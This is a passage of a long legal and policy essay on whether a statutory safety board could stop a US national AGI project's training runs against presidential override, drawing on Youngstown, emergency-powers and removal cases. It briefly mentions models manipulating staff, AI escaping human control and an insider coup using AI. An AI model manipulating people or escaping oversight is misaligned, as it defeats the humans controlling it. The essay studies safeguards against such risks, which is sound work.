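# Whether Safety Vetoes Inside a National AGI Project Would Survive Emergency and Executive Override

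## Proposed safety vetoes and the ways around them

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches or exceeds people at nearly all cognitive work. Private companies lead the effort to build it. In a national AGI project, the US government would direct the work, whether by taking over existing laboratories, hiring them on contract or building its own. The United States has no publicly known programme of this kind, but government advisers and independent analysts have proposed one, and some of them have also proposed ways to restrain it.

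The proposed designs centre on a safety veto, which is any power inside the project to prevent a training run (the weeks or months of computation in which a model learns) or a deployment on safety grounds. The common objection is that the project would sit in the executive branch, which the president heads, and that a president who wanted a model trained could get it trained anyway. An override is any act, lawful or unlawful, by which the president or a subordinate makes work proceed despite a safety veto.

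### How close the United States is to a national project

Harris and Harris (2025) recall in *America's Superintelligence Project* that people in Silicon Valley had discussed a "Manhattan Project" for AI for years before Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, brought the idea to a wide public with a manifesto in June 2024. That November, the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission formally recommended that Congress fund a "Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI. MeriTalk, a news site on government technology, reported that this was the first of the Commission's 32 recommendations. The Commission defined AGI as systems at least as good as people across all cognitive domains, and repeated this definition in *Two Loops* (2026).

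The Commission only advises Congress (Axios, *U.S.-China commission pushes race to AGI*, 2025), and its advice met resistance even from some people who want a large federal effort. *Beyond a Manhattan Project for Artificial General Intelligence* (Chessen and Martell, 2025) argued that secret, centralised development would concentrate power and feed public suspicion. Martell had been the Pentagon's first chief digital and AI officer. He and Chessen preferred the Apollo programme as a model because it was public and led by civilians.

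In November 2025 President Donald Trump launched the Genesis Mission with an executive order that also drew a comparison with the Manhattan Project, though AGI is not among its aims. The order, *Launching the Genesis Mission* (2025), directs the Secretary of Energy to combine the national laboratories' supercomputers and the government's scientific datasets into one platform, train scientific models on it, and build AI agents that test hypotheses and automate research. The Department of Energy (2025) said the goal was to double the productivity and impact of American science and engineering within a decade. Benson Pham, in the Hamiltonian Journal's *Arsenal of Democratic Cognition*, calls Genesis a government-lab science platform by design and wants Congress to add a National AGI Consortium, with a joint board on which private firms would hold the majority. The board would coordinate energy,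 computing and research money, but Pham does not give it the power to stop a training run.

The Genesis order creates neither a safety board nor a veto. It contains rules on cybersecurity and on vetting users, and it allows the secretary to put a senior political appointee in charge of daily operations. The secretary reports once a year to the president, through the president's science adviser and the budget director. Under a closing clause that is standard in executive orders, the order creates no right that anyone could enforce in court. A safety veto based on such an order would be weak because the president who signed the order could revoke it and an outsider would have little ground to sue.

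Federal involvement deepened in 2026. In June, Trump signed a national security memorandum that called for closer partnerships with AI companies (Government Executive, *Trump memo pushes national security agencies to move faster on AI*, 2026). The same week, he spoke warmly of a public stake in those companies (Lichtenberg, *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie*, 2026). By late October, Ackerman was arguing for full public ownership in *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies* (2026).

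Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force on 4 October 2026 to take charge of "coordinating the effort of the Federal Government" (ABC News, *President Donald Trump announces creation of 'Super Intelligence Force' AI task force*, 2026), but the force builds nothing itself. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs it, and it answers to Trump and the White House chief of staff (Fortune, *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton*, 2026). It has no statutory authority (Stan, *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force*, 2026). At its first official meeting, on 15 October, it adopted a charter, began a 120-day period for settling how the government should handle the technology, and commissioned a report on AI risk. It did not take up any new laws or rules at that meeting (Stan, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*,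 2026), though one of its vice chairs is to build a system through which companies report breaches and other failures. The safety veto of a national AGI project therefore exists only as a proposal, and evidence on how it would fare has to come from other institutions.

### A board with authority from Congress

*Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) contains the most detailed of the proposed designs. It assumes that the government has already brought AGI development under its direct control, takes no position on whether that would be wise, and proposes ways to reduce the danger. Its main proposal is a civilian-led board of technical experts with legal authority from an act of Congress.

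Hastings-Woodhouse models the board's membership on the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board, which has up to five members, nominated by the president and confirmed by the Senate, with no more than three from one party. The Energy Department must respond to that board's recommendations but may reject them. Hastings-Woodhouse wants binding power, and finds a closer precedent in the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, whose five commissioners make binding rules for reactors. Choosing members would be harder than in the nuclear field because AI experts disagree widely about catastrophic risk. Hastings-Woodhouse cites a survey of 111 AI experts in which most had not heard of basic concepts in the study of that risk.

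The board would vote at four kinds of checkpoint in the life of a single model:

- before pre-training, the first and largest stage of training;
- after pre-training and before post-training, the stage in which engineers tune the model's behaviour;
- before anyone in the project uses the model internally, for example to speed up research;
- before the model gains access to further systems, data or computing resources.

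At each decision point, the technical teams would have to present a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the system is safe in a particular setting. Going ahead would require a supermajority. If the teams could not make the case, the model would not advance, even if nobody had shown it to be dangerous. Hastings-Woodhouse accepts that complete safety cases for models much more advanced than today's are not yet possible, and concludes that pauses are likely to be necessary. A board under these rules would therefore refuse often, perhaps for long periods, and a president would repeatedly have to decide whether to accept the refusal or override it.

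Under a separate proposed veto, any member of the technical staff who suspects extreme and imminent danger could halt a training run at once. The instruction would go to a single senior colleague on rotating duty, who stays away from the model in case it has learned to manipulate people. Whoever called the halt might then have an hour to justify it to the project's compliance and risk monitoring teams. If they found the threat credible, the matter would go to the board and a designated senior official of the executive branch within several more hours. Longer pauses would need more senior approval. Hastings-Woodhouse compares the arrangement with Toyota's factories, where any worker can pull a cord to stop production, and concedes that a saboteur could misuse the veto. A more cautious version would let staff only request a pause.

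Under Hastings-Woodhouse's proposal, the president could also order an immediate halt without anyone else's approval, for instance during a diplomatic crisis with a country alarmed by American progress. The order would have to go through the designated person on site, because the data centres would have no connection to outside networks. Resuming training after a pause would require a supermajority of the board. Read literally, this requirement applies even to a pause that the president ordered.

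The design covers in detail who may stop work but has little on what happens if a president orders the work to continue. Hastings-Woodhouse explains how members would join the board but gives no rule on when a president may dismiss them. The report mentions the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law on defence supplies, as a possible means of founding the project but does not consider its use against the board. One of the crisis scenarios is an "internal coup", in which a group inside the project tries to seize power with the help of its AI. The suggested responses are emergency shutdown and military intervention, which the president would command. However, Hastings-Woodhouse places the concentration of power outside the report's scope, and the design is mainly meant to deal with an AI that escapes human control.

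The board's limited remit would cause trouble sooner than a coup. Hastings-Woodhouse confines the board to technical safety and leaves strategy to others, but grants that the two can't be cleanly separated, because worry about a rival can change how much risk people will accept. A president can accept the board's finding that the run carries, say, a 2% chance of disaster, and reply that losing to China carries a greater one. That is a strategic judgement, which the design leaves to others. Hastings-Woodhouse also proposes an intelligence division, separate from the teams that build the models, to track foreign progress so that nobody with an interest in speed could exaggerate it. Several Manhattan Project scientists later believed that inaccurate assessments of German and Soviet progress had driven their own haste. Better intelligence would help an honest president weigh the risks, but it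 would not stop a president who was determined to proceed.

### The nuclear chain of command as a model

Harris and Harris wrote their report for the firm Gladstone AI after a year of work and interviews with more than 100 specialists, including constitutional lawyers. The report is about superintelligence, AI significantly more capable than people at all tasks. One chapter covers the people in charge of it. Harris and Harris argue that if the project succeeds, a handful of people will control a technology that could reshape the world, and a political appointee serving four years might hold more power than any leader in history. They look to the nuclear chain of command for ways to ensure that no person or group can use the technology unchecked.

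Their concrete proposals include a significant budget of computing power and talent for research on controlling AI, legal protection for whistleblowers, and a duty to report problems. They want oversight staff to talk constantly with researchers, because they say some companies use policy teams to filter what the government hears. They would also require that the project be able to halt if there were signs of a serious security breach, that control was too difficult, or that oversight itself was failing. The last trigger is closer to the problem of override than any on Hastings-Woodhouse's list.

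Harris and Harris do not settle who would give the order to halt. They also leave open how many people should have to sign off independently on a major decision, which decisions count as major, who would check the signatories for duress or foreign influence, and how to remove a compromised leader through a procedure that cannot itself be compromised. A board designer would need answers to these questions before the first training run. Harris and Harris make them harder to answer by asking that the project answer to elected representatives as the military answers to civilian leaders, because the military chain of command ends with the president. If several independent people must consent and the president is also the final authority, the two principles conflict when the president wants to go ahead and the others do not.

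The report also names speed and secrecy as hard requirements that any check has to compete with. Checks take time to set up and slow the work, and preventing leaks requires limiting the most sensitive information to a small circle. A president who wanted to bypass a board could cite both requirements.

### Stop orders and certification gates

A safety veto can be a stop order, which lets work proceed unless the holder halts it, or a certification gate, which blocks work until the holder approves it. In Hastings-Woodhouse's design, the halt that a junior engineer can call is a stop order, and the checkpoints are certification gates. Either form is a statutory stop authority if it is created by an act of Congress rather than by an executive order or the project's own policy.

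If a president dismisses everyone who can issue a stop order, the work can continue without breaking the rule because nobody is left to object. Dismissing everyone who can open a certification gate leaves the work blocked until the president installs replacements, persuades Congress to change the law, or orders the run without a certificate. The engineers and contractors who carry out that last order will know that the certificate is missing, and some may ask their lawyers about it.

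A gate is more disruptive in ordinary times because it blocks harmless work along with dangerous work whenever members quarrel or seats stand empty. A supermajority rule makes this worse. On a board of five, any requirement above a bare majority means at least four votes, so two members can hold up the project. If the law counts empty seats toward the total, two vacancies can do the same, which would give a veto to any group of senators able to delay confirmations. Supporters of a national project could fairly object to that, and a president could use their objection to justify an override.

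### An example board and six routes around it

This section uses one imaginary case to compare very different historical episodes. Congress creates a national AGI project with a budget of $10 billion, which is small compared with the $100 billion a year that Chessen and Martell give as the present-day equivalent of Apollo. A safety board of five members with six-year terms must certify each training run that uses more than a set amount of computing power, or compute. The appropriation reserves 20% of the budget, $2 billion, for safety work. The engineers prepare a run above the threshold, and the board refuses to certify it. The president, citing a rival's progress, orders the run.

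Better algorithms let engineers get more capability from the same chips, so if Congress set the threshold at a fixed amount of raw compute, it would let stronger and stronger models through without a certificate. Hastings-Woodhouse prefers a measure of "effective compute" that accounts for these gains, and notes that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have set their own testing intervals at twofold, fourfold and sixfold increases in effective compute, respectively.

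A patient president could simply wait. With evenly staggered terms a seat on the example board would open about every 14 months, so a president would fill three or four of the five in a single term. A rival's progress is an argument against waiting, and a president in a hurry has six other routes:

1. Claim constitutional power. The president asserts that the commander in chief may order the run whatever Congress has enacted. Harry Truman relied on a claim of this sort when his government seized the steel mills in 1952.
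2. Invoke an emergency statute. The president finds an existing law, such as the Defense Production Act, and argues that it permits what the board has forbidden. The government's threat to use that act against Anthropic in 2026 shows how far its wording might stretch.
3. Dismiss the holders. The president removes the members who voted no and appoints others. Whether six-year terms offer any protection depends on the court rulings of 2026 on removal.
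4. Act in secret. The president has the run carried out at a classified site and tells neither the board nor Congress. The Iran-Contra affair of the 1980s is the closest precedent.
5. Move or withhold money. The budget office shifts the $2 billion to training, or leaves it unspent until the safety teams fall apart. Past presidents have tried both methods, with the border wall and with foreign aid.
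6. Take physical control. The president sends people to the data centre to start the run themselves. Cold War missiles that needed two countries' keys to launch were an attempt to make this impossible.

A president may need more than one of these methods. If a run requires the board's certification, dismissing the board does not remove that requirement, so the president must also fill the seats or claim a power to proceed without the board. A run that needs a very large data centre is also hard to keep secret. Harris and Harris's interviewees all said that the United States could not hide the energy use of such a project from adversaries. However, a foreign intelligence service that sees a power plant in satellite images still would not know whether a safety board had approved the run.

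The example also has features that the routes don't cover. The president goes ahead because of a rival's progress, as Truman did with the hydrogen bomb in 1950. The board has to stay independent while the government insists that national survival depends on the board's cooperation, as the Federal Reserve had to during and after the Second World War. Someone at a keyboard has to carry out the order, and scientists and officials have sometimes refused or resigned. Even a board that loses may have made the override slow, public and politically damaging. Richard Nixon had the Watergate special prosecutor dismissed in 1973, but the investigation continued.

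## The steel seizure of 1952 and whether a statute binds a wartime president

If a president claimed constitutional authority to order the run that the example board rejected, the claim would repeat an argument that Harry Truman's lawyers lost at the U.S. Supreme Court in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* (1952). American lawyers still begin with that case when a president's order conflicts with a statute.

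### Truman takes the steel mills

Late in 1951 the steel companies and their workers disagreed over a new contract. The United States was fighting in Korea, and almost every weapon contained steel. Truman sent the dispute to the federal Wage Stabilization Board, which won a 99-day postponement of the strike. The union accepted the board's proposals, the companies rejected them, and the union called a nationwide strike for 12:01 a.m. on 9 April 1952. A few hours before the deadline Truman ordered his secretary of commerce, Charles Sawyer, to take possession of most of the country's steel mills and keep them running. Sawyer told the companies' presidents to stay on and manage the plants for the government.

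Truman could have acted under a statute. The Taft–Hartley Act of 1947 let a president order strikers back to work for 80 days, but Congress had passed it over Truman's veto and it was known as an anti-labour law, according to the introduction to Teaching American History's *Youngstown Sheet and Tube Co. v. Sawyer*. The Selective Service Act of 1948 let the government seize a plant that failed to fill a military order. The Defense Production Act also allowed some seizures, though the government called its procedure "much too cumbersome, involved, and time-consuming" for the crisis. A president could make the same complaint about a safety board that wants six more weeks of tests.

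Congress had also refused to grant the power that Truman used. While writing the Taft–Hartley Act, it rejected an amendment that would have let the government seize plants to prevent strikes in an emergency.

The companies obeyed under protest and sued Sawyer. On 30 April a district judge ordered Sawyer to end the seizure, and an appeals court suspended that order the same day. The Supreme Court took the case on 3 May, heard argument on 12 and 13 May, and ruled six to three against the government on 2 June, 55 days after the seizure. Truman returned the mills, and the steelworkers went on strike for 53 days.

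Justice Hugo Black wrote for the Court that a president's power must come from an act of Congress or from the Constitution. The government did not claim that any statute authorized the seizure. Black also rejected its argument that the president could act as commander in chief, because that role did not include taking private property to stop a labour dispute from halting production.

The other five justices in the majority each wrote separately, and some of them left a president more power to act than Black did. Tom Clark believed that the Constitution gives presidents extensive authority in a grave emergency if Congress has laid down no procedure. He voted against Truman because Congress had laid down several and Truman had not followed them. Harold Burton said he was not deciding what a president could do about an imminent invasion or threatened attack. The three dissenters, led by Chief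 Justice Fred Vinson, argued that Truman was carrying out defence programmes that Congress itself had approved and that could not continue without steel. They also pointed out that he had reported the seizure to Congress the next morning and acknowledged that it might prefer another course, but Congress took no action.

Clark's vote matters most for the design of a safety board because he would have judged the seizure by the gravity of the crisis if Congress had been silent. A president would face that looser test if the board existed only under project policy. If Congress had created the board by statute, it would already have prescribed a procedure for the president to follow.

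### Jackson's three categories

Justice Robert Jackson had been Franklin Roosevelt's attorney general and had defended broad presidential powers in that job. His separate opinion has had more influence on later courts than Black's. Jackson thought that a president's power rises and falls with what Congress has done, and he sorted cases into three groups, now known as the Youngstown categories:

- **With Congress's authority.** Presidential power is greatest here because it combines the president's own powers with everything that Congress can delegate. Jackson cited *Curtiss-Wright* (1936), in which the Court upheld Roosevelt's ban on arms sales to two warring South American countries. Congress had authorised the ban.
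- **In Congress's silence.** Jackson called this a "zone of twilight", in which both branches may have power and events tend to settle the matter. Abraham Lincoln suspended habeas corpus, a prisoner's right to have a judge review the detention, at a time when nobody knew whether a president could. Congress later ratified the decision.
- **Against Congress's will.** The president's power is at its "lowest ebb" and consists of the president's own constitutional powers minus whatever powers Congress has over the matter. Jackson's example was Roosevelt's attempt to dismiss a federal trade commissioner, which the Court ruled unlawful in *Humphrey's Executor* (1935), a precedent that it reconsidered in *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026).

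Jackson classed the steel seizure as contrary to Congress's will. The government admitted that no statute authorised it, and Congress had already addressed the subject in three laws on related seizures and strikes. Truman could therefore win only if Congress had no power to legislate on seizing the mills.

The example board's case belongs in the same category, because an act of Congress forbids the run that the president has ordered. The president's lawyers would probably first try to move the dispute into a more favourable category. They might cite another statute that seemed to authorise the run, or call the run an "upgrade" to an existing model and argue that Congress had never dealt with upgrades. If those arguments failed, they would have to claim that the power to train AI for national defence belongs to the president alone.

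### The argument for Congress

The Constitution gives Congress the power to raise and support armies, provide a navy, make rules for the armed forces and appropriate money. Jackson wrote that Congress cannot take command of the forces away from the president, but that only Congress can give the president forces to command. He also wrote that Congress may decide how the government buys military supplies. A national AGI project would depend on Congress for its money and probably for its legal existence, and training a model for it is more like building a weapon than directing troops.

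The oldest precedent is *Little v. Barreme* (1804), which Clark relied on in the steel case. During an undeclared naval war with France, Congress authorised the navy to seize American ships sailing to French ports. The executive instructed captains to seize ships coming from French ports as well. Captain George Little seized the *Flying Fish* as it sailed from a French port, and the Court held him liable for damages. Chief Justice John Marshall thought that the president might have had the power to order such seizures if Congress had not legislated on the matter. But by authorising only the seizure of ships sailing to French ports, Congress had ruled out seizing ships coming from them, and the president's instructions could not protect Little from liability.

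The Court applied the same principle in *Hamdan v. Rumsfeld* (2006). President George W. Bush had set up military commissions to try prisoners held at Guantánamo Bay, and the Court ruled that they violated both the Uniform Code of Military Justice and the Geneva Conventions. It wrote that a president may not disregard limits that Congress has set in a proper exercise of its war powers. Hamdan had been captured in an armed conflict, and the government called the trials part of waging it, so the president's military claim was stronger than it would be for an AI training run in Tennessee or Texas.

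Presidents have also obeyed such limits without a court order. In 1940, when Britain badly needed ships, Jackson, then Roosevelt's attorney general, advised him that one statute allowed him to transfer old destroyers but another prohibited him from transferring small torpedo boats still under construction. Roosevelt sent the destroyers and kept the boats. Jackson cited the episode in a footnote to his 1952 opinion in the steel case.

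Barron and Lederman (2008), in *The Commander in Chief at the Lowest Ebb*, tested this pattern against every case they could find since 1789 in which a president claimed a war power that Congress could not limit. Throughout that period, Congress regulated the armed forces and even the conduct of particular wars, and until recent decades presidents generally accepted its right to do so. Barron and Lederman grant that this agreement was not constant and that history does not settle the constitutional question. The record still undercuts any president's claim that commanders in chief have always been free of such statutes.

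They also concede that the president has one exclusive power, the "prerogative of superintendence" over the armed forces. Congress may write rules for the forces, but the president stays at the head of them. A stop order could conflict with this power. If board members can order staff at a military data centre to halt a run, a president can argue that Congress has created a rival commander. A certification gate is easier to defend because the board commands nobody. The statute itself forbids the run until the board issues a certificate. Placing the project in a civilian department would also help.

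### The argument for the president

The justices in *Hamdan* also quoted an 1866 opinion stating that Congress "cannot direct the conduct of campaigns". Before Barron and Lederman's study, most scholars of war powers accepted some version of this limit. A president could argue that in a race with a hostile state the training schedule is the campaign, and that five board members cannot be allowed to direct it.

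Lawyers in the Bush Justice Department took the limit much further. Two weeks after the attacks of 11 September 2001, they advised in an opinion that no statute could restrict the president's choice of military response to terrorism. In another opinion, in August 2002, they concluded that Congress could not regulate the interrogation of enemy fighters, even through the federal law against torture. Luban (2008), in *On the Commander in Chief Power*, writes that the administration believed other branches neither could nor should second-guess the president's military decisions, and that a department lawyer asserted that the president is always right under the law of war.

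The department withdrew the interrogation opinion in 2004. Dehn (2011) noted in *The Commander-in-Chief and the Necessities of War* that by 2011 the next administration had largely abandoned claims to complete presidential control over war. No court had endorsed those claims. But officials had already acted on the opinions, while most of the public did not know they existed. Officials could likewise act on a legal opinion about AI at the data centre long before a judge saw it.

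*Zivotofsky v. Kerry* (2015) supports the president better, because the Court ruled for the executive against an act of Congress. A 2002 statute let Americans born in Jerusalem have "Israel" recorded as their birthplace on their passports. Successive administrations refused to comply, because the United States then took no position on sovereignty over the city. The Court held that only the president may recognise foreign governments and their territory, and that Congress could not force the president to contradict that recognition in an official document. Chief Justice John Roberts wrote in dissent that the Court had never before accepted a president's direct defiance of an act of Congress in foreign affairs.

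The ruling shows that a president can win even when acting against the will of Congress, but it applies poorly to AI. The justices reasoned that the country needs a single voice on which governments it recognises, and they relied on the president's constitutional role in receiving ambassadors. No clause in the Constitution gives the president a comparable role in developing technology.

Jackson's opinion gives a president a better argument for overriding a safety veto. He said he would give the president the widest latitude to command the nation's forces when they were "turned against the outside world", and much less when the president used military power at home. He also stressed that the mills were private property. In a government-owned project, the president would not be seizing private property, and the stated purpose would be defence against a foreign rival.

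The strength of these arguments depends on what the president wants to do with the AI. A new training run resembles procurement, which Jackson assigned to Congress. Using a finished model to direct missile defences during an attack resembles the conduct of a campaign. A statutory checkpoint before training therefore has a stronger legal basis than one that governs how the armed forces use a model in combat. Of Hastings-Woodhouse's four checkpoints, the two before and after pre-training would be the easiest to defend, and the one on giving a model access to further systems would be the hardest if those systems were weapons.

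### What a declared emergency adds

A declaration of national emergency does not suspend ordinary law. Under the National Emergencies Act of 1976, it lets the president use special powers that Congress has granted in other statutes, but the president must specify which ones. Many statutes grant such powers, and Jackson recalled that the attorney general had already listed 99 of them in 1939. A declaration would therefore help a president override the example board only if one of those statutes could authorize a run without a certificate.

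Congress finds it hard to end an emergency once a president has declared one. The 1976 act let the two houses end one by a joint vote, without the president's signature. In *INS v. Chadha* (1983) the Court ruled that Congress cannot take legally binding action of this kind without presenting it to the president for signature or veto. Congress amended the act in 1985 and now has to pass an ordinary law to end an emergency. A president will usually veto a bill that ends their own emergency, so opponents need two-thirds of both houses.

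In the U.S. Supreme Court's *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump* (2026), Chief Justice Roberts wrote that a president gains power under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977 by declaring an emergency, and that only a veto-proof majority in Congress can restrain the use of that power. He added that dozens of emergencies remained in force under the act, the oldest dating from the Iranian hostage crisis more than four decades earlier.

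That act lets a president "regulate" imports to deal with an unusual threat from abroad. In 2025 Donald Trump declared emergencies over illegal drugs and trade deficits and used the act to impose tariffs on almost every trading partner. The total rate on most Chinese goods reached 145% at one point. On 20 February 2026 the Court ruled, again by six votes to three, that the act gives no power to impose tariffs. The majority reasoned that "regulate" does not ordinarily include taxing, and that when Congress grants tariff powers, it does so expressly and with limits.

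The six agreed on little beyond that. Roberts, Neil Gorsuch and Amy Coney Barrett relied on the major questions doctrine, which requires the executive to point to clear authority from Congress before taking a step of vast economic and political importance. Elena Kagan, Sonia Sotomayor and Ketanji Brown Jackson thought an ordinary reading of the statute was enough. Brett Kavanaugh, joined in dissent by Clarence Thomas and Samuel Alito, thought the act plainly covered tariffs and that the doctrine does not apply in foreign affairs, where Congress usually means to give presidents broad discretion.

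These divisions could matter a great deal if a president relied on a vaguely worded security statute to override the example board. The three dissenters would read the statute generously. Kagan and her colleagues do not accept the major questions doctrine, and in earlier cases they read emergency powers over student debt and workplace vaccination broadly. The government also made the tariff case easier by conceding that a president has no inherent power to impose tariffs in peacetime, and it would make no such concession about defence technology. Drawing on Gorsuch's opinion, Del Terzo (2026), in *Article I and the Major Questions Doctrine After Learning Resources*, asks what power a president would have left if the statute did not authorise the action. The president had none over tariffs, but Del Terzo thinks a president could plausibly claim some over technology with clear military uses.

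Dreeben (2026) points out in *Constitutional Duels in the Court's Rejection of Trump's Tariffs* that the Court also left open whether war would change the result and whether judges can review a president's finding that an emergency exists. Dreeben, who spent more than 30 years at the Justice Department, expects sceptical judges to read emergency statutes narrowly to avoid calling a president's emergency a fiction.

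Kavanaugh wrote in his dissent, citing *Hamdan*, that when Congress writes a narrow law on foreign affairs, the Court has enforced its limits as written. This should encourage anyone drafting a safety statute, because all nine justices might take an explicit prohibition seriously, even though they would disagree about a vague grant of power.

### Who could sue over a secret run

The steel companies were ideal plaintiffs because they owned the mills, knew within hours that the government had seized them, and could afford lawyers. In federal court a plaintiff needs standing, which means a concrete injury that the defendant caused and that a ruling could remedy. If the government trains a model on its own computers, it takes no one's property, so no one has the kind of injury the steel companies had.

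An ordinary citizen could sue over the risk of catastrophe, but courts usually reject claims based on injuries that a plaintiff shares with the whole population. Members of Congress would also have trouble, because in *Raines v. Byrd* (1997) the Court turned away legislators who complained that a law had weakened their votes. Members of the safety board would have a better claim, because they could say that the president had nullified their votes. However, the Justice Department normally represents federal agencies in court, and here it would be defending the president. Judges might also see the case as a dispute within the executive branch that courts should not settle.

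A contractor or an engineer would have a stronger case. A cloud company ordered to carry out an uncertified run would face legal risk whether it obeyed or refused, and an engineer fired for refusing would have lost a salary. Both would also know about the run, unlike most other plaintiffs.

Secrecy has defeated such suits before, even where Congress had written an explicit ban. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act of 1978 set the exclusive procedures for certain wiretaps inside the United States and made violations a crime. After September 2001 Bush secretly authorised the National Security Agency to intercept some international calls without the warrants that the act required. The public learned of the programme in December 2005, and a district judge ruled it unlawful in 2006. The government brought it under court supervision in January 2007, more than five years after it began. Later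 that year an appeals court threw out the case because the plaintiffs could not prove that the agency had listened to them. The Supreme Court took a similarly strict view of standing in another surveillance case, *Clapper v. Amnesty International* (2013).

Even a plaintiff with standing might win too late. *Youngstown* took only 55 days, which was exceptionally quick, but a training run can finish in that time. The government also kept the mills throughout because the appeals court had suspended the judge's order. The tariff litigation was slower, and the first tariffs, which Trump announced on 1 February 2025, were still in force when the justices ruled more than a year later. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Rules Against Tariffs Imposed Under the International Emergency Economic Powers* (2026), the lower courts had put their rulings against the tariffs on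 hold. The justices also ordered one of the two suits dismissed because the plaintiffs had filed it in the wrong court.

A late court ruling would remedy less if the government had seized an AI model rather than a steel mill. The government could return the mills in working order. A judge could order it to lock away or delete a model, but could not erase what the staff had learned and would struggle to confirm that no copy remained.

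### Immunity, pardons and criminal penalties

Congress could make it a crime to start a run without a certificate, but the president would have little to fear from such a law after *Trump v. United States* (2024). The Court held that a former president has absolute immunity from prosecution for using the president's exclusive powers, which it described in Jackson's words as "conclusive and preclusive," and at least presumptive immunity for other official acts. If Congress can constitutionally ban uncertified runs, ordering one is not an exclusive power, but the order would almost certainly count as an official act. A prosecutor would then have to show that the charge posed no danger of intruding on executive branch functions, and could not use the president's motives to argue that the act was unofficial.

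The officials and engineers who carried out the order would not share that immunity, but the president could pardon them. A president can pardon people before they are charged, as Gerald Ford did for Richard Nixon in 1974, but cannot pardon a crime not yet committed. Staff would therefore begin the run with only the promise of a pardon. They might also have a Justice Department opinion that the order was lawful, and prosecutors would hesitate to charge anyone who had relied on their own department's advice.

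A pardon covers only federal offences. A company could still owe damages or lose its contracts, and Congress could still impeach officials who took part. Captain Little personally owed damages for seizing the *Flying Fish*, though Congress later reimbursed him. Modern law protects federal employees from most personal damages claims, so Congress would have to provide for such claims expressly if it wanted the risk of liability to make engineers weigh the order carefully.

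That weighing would be uncomfortable. Maurer (2025), an article on defiance in the armed forces, opens with an old judicial statement that subordinate officers have no right to review the president's decision, and later discusses a limited safe-harbour statute for those who defy orders. For the example board, Congress could protect any employee who declines to start a run without seeing the certificate. The employee would only have to check for the certificate, not judge the president's strategy or the model's safety.

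### Writing the stop authority into law

A statutory stop authority first needs an express ban. Congress should forbid any officer, employee or contractor to begin or continue a covered run without a certificate, in peace or war, and should define a run broadly enough that nobody can evade the ban by renaming one. It should also specify that no other law permits an uncertified run unless that law refers to the ban by name. Truman lost partly because Congress had rejected an amendment five years earlier, but a future court may give legislative history less weight than text. Del Terzo recounts how explicit text limited Trump in his first term, when federal judges blocked his attempt to ban the video app TikTok because the emergency powers act expressly exempted informational materials. Banning spending on uncertified runs would add a separate constitutional argument.

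Second, the statute should contain no emergency waiver. If Congress lets the president waive the certificate in an emergency, the president overrides the board with Congress's authority, where Jackson thought presidential power was greatest, and judges may refuse to ask whether the emergency is real. A true emergency could arrive while the board is wrong, deadlocked or short of members, but Congress could then pass a law authorising a particular run, and it could adopt fast voting rules for that purpose in advance. A president who wanted the run would need majorities in both houses to allow it, which reverses the position under *Chadha*, where opponents of a declared emergency need two-thirds of both houses to stop it. The country would have to wait for the vote, but Jackson thought that acceptable because Congress had shown that it could grant emergency powers quickly and safely.

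The third choice is to name plaintiffs in the statute, preferably several, since courts might reject one of them. Congress cannot give someone standing just by naming them, but it can create rights whose loss counts as an injury. In *Federal Election Commission v. Akins* (1998), the Court let voters sue for information they claimed a disclosure law entitled them to. A duty to publish the existence of each certificate, without technical details, might support a similar suit. The board should have its own lawyers and express permission to sue the official who carries out the order, as the steel companies sued Sawyer. Since a president may dismiss the board, the statute should also let a contractor ask a court for instructions before it obeys, and make the contractor liable if it proceeds without a certificate.

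Finally, the case needs a fast route through the courts. Congress should choose one court with secure facilities and judges cleared to see classified evidence, to avoid months of dispute over where the case belongs, and allow a direct appeal to the Supreme Court. It should also state that courts may review the president's action. Congress has barred such review when the president blocks a foreign takeover of an American company. In an AI case, the judge would need to decide only whether the run was above the threshold and whether the board had certified it, not how dangerous the model was or how far rivals had progressed.

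A fast ruling will not be enough unless the training run stops while the court decides, so the statute should suspend the run automatically when a suit is filed. Federal contracting law already has a similar rule. Under a 1984 act, a losing bidder who promptly protests to congressional auditors can automatically halt work on the contract. The Reagan administration told agencies to ignore the rule as unconstitutional, but a federal appeals court upheld it in 1986. However, Congress let agencies proceed despite a protest in "urgent and compelling circumstances", and a president in an AI race would immediately claim that exception.

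## The 2026 removal rulings and fixed-term safety boards

A president who cannot change a law against uncertified training runs may try to replace the officials who issue the certificates. American boards have traditionally had two protections against this. Members serve fixed terms, and for-cause protection lets the president dismiss them only for stated reasons, such as neglect of duty. On 29 June 2026 the Supreme Court removed for-cause protection from most boards, so fixed terms now do little to protect their members, because the president can dismiss them before their terms end.

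### Humphrey's Executor and the independent commission

Congress first used this plan in 1887 for a railway regulator, and again in 1914 for the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair competition. The FTC's five commissioners serve staggered seven-year terms, and no more than three may belong to one party. The statute let a president dismiss them only for "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office".

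Franklin Roosevelt tested the rule in 1933 when he dismissed William Humphrey, a conservative FTC commissioner who opposed his policies, in a one-line letter that gave no cause. Humphrey died soon afterwards, and his executor sued for the unpaid salary. In *Humphrey's Executor* (1935), the Court ruled unanimously for the estate. Nine years earlier, in *Myers v. United States*, it had held that a president could dismiss a postmaster without the Senate's consent. The justices distinguished the two cases by reasoning that a postmaster was purely executive, while the FTC filled in the details of laws for Congress and helped courts settle cases. They added that someone who holds office at another person's pleasure cannot be relied on to resist that person's will.

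Congress later created dozens of agencies of this type, including the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which Hastings-Woodhouse cites as a precedent for a board with binding powers. Meanwhile, the Court came to doubt its own reasoning. In 1988 it conceded that the FTC's powers would by then count as executive, and in 2010 and 2020 it refused to extend the 1935 ruling to agencies with new structures.

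### Why the Court overruled it

In March 2025 Donald Trump dismissed the FTC's two Democratic commissioners, Rebecca Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya, telling them that their continued service was inconsistent with his administration's priorities. That is not one of the statutory grounds for removal. Slaughter sued and won in the lower courts, but the Supreme Court ruled against her six to three in *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026). The Court struck down the commissioners' protection from removal and overruled *Humphrey's Executor*.

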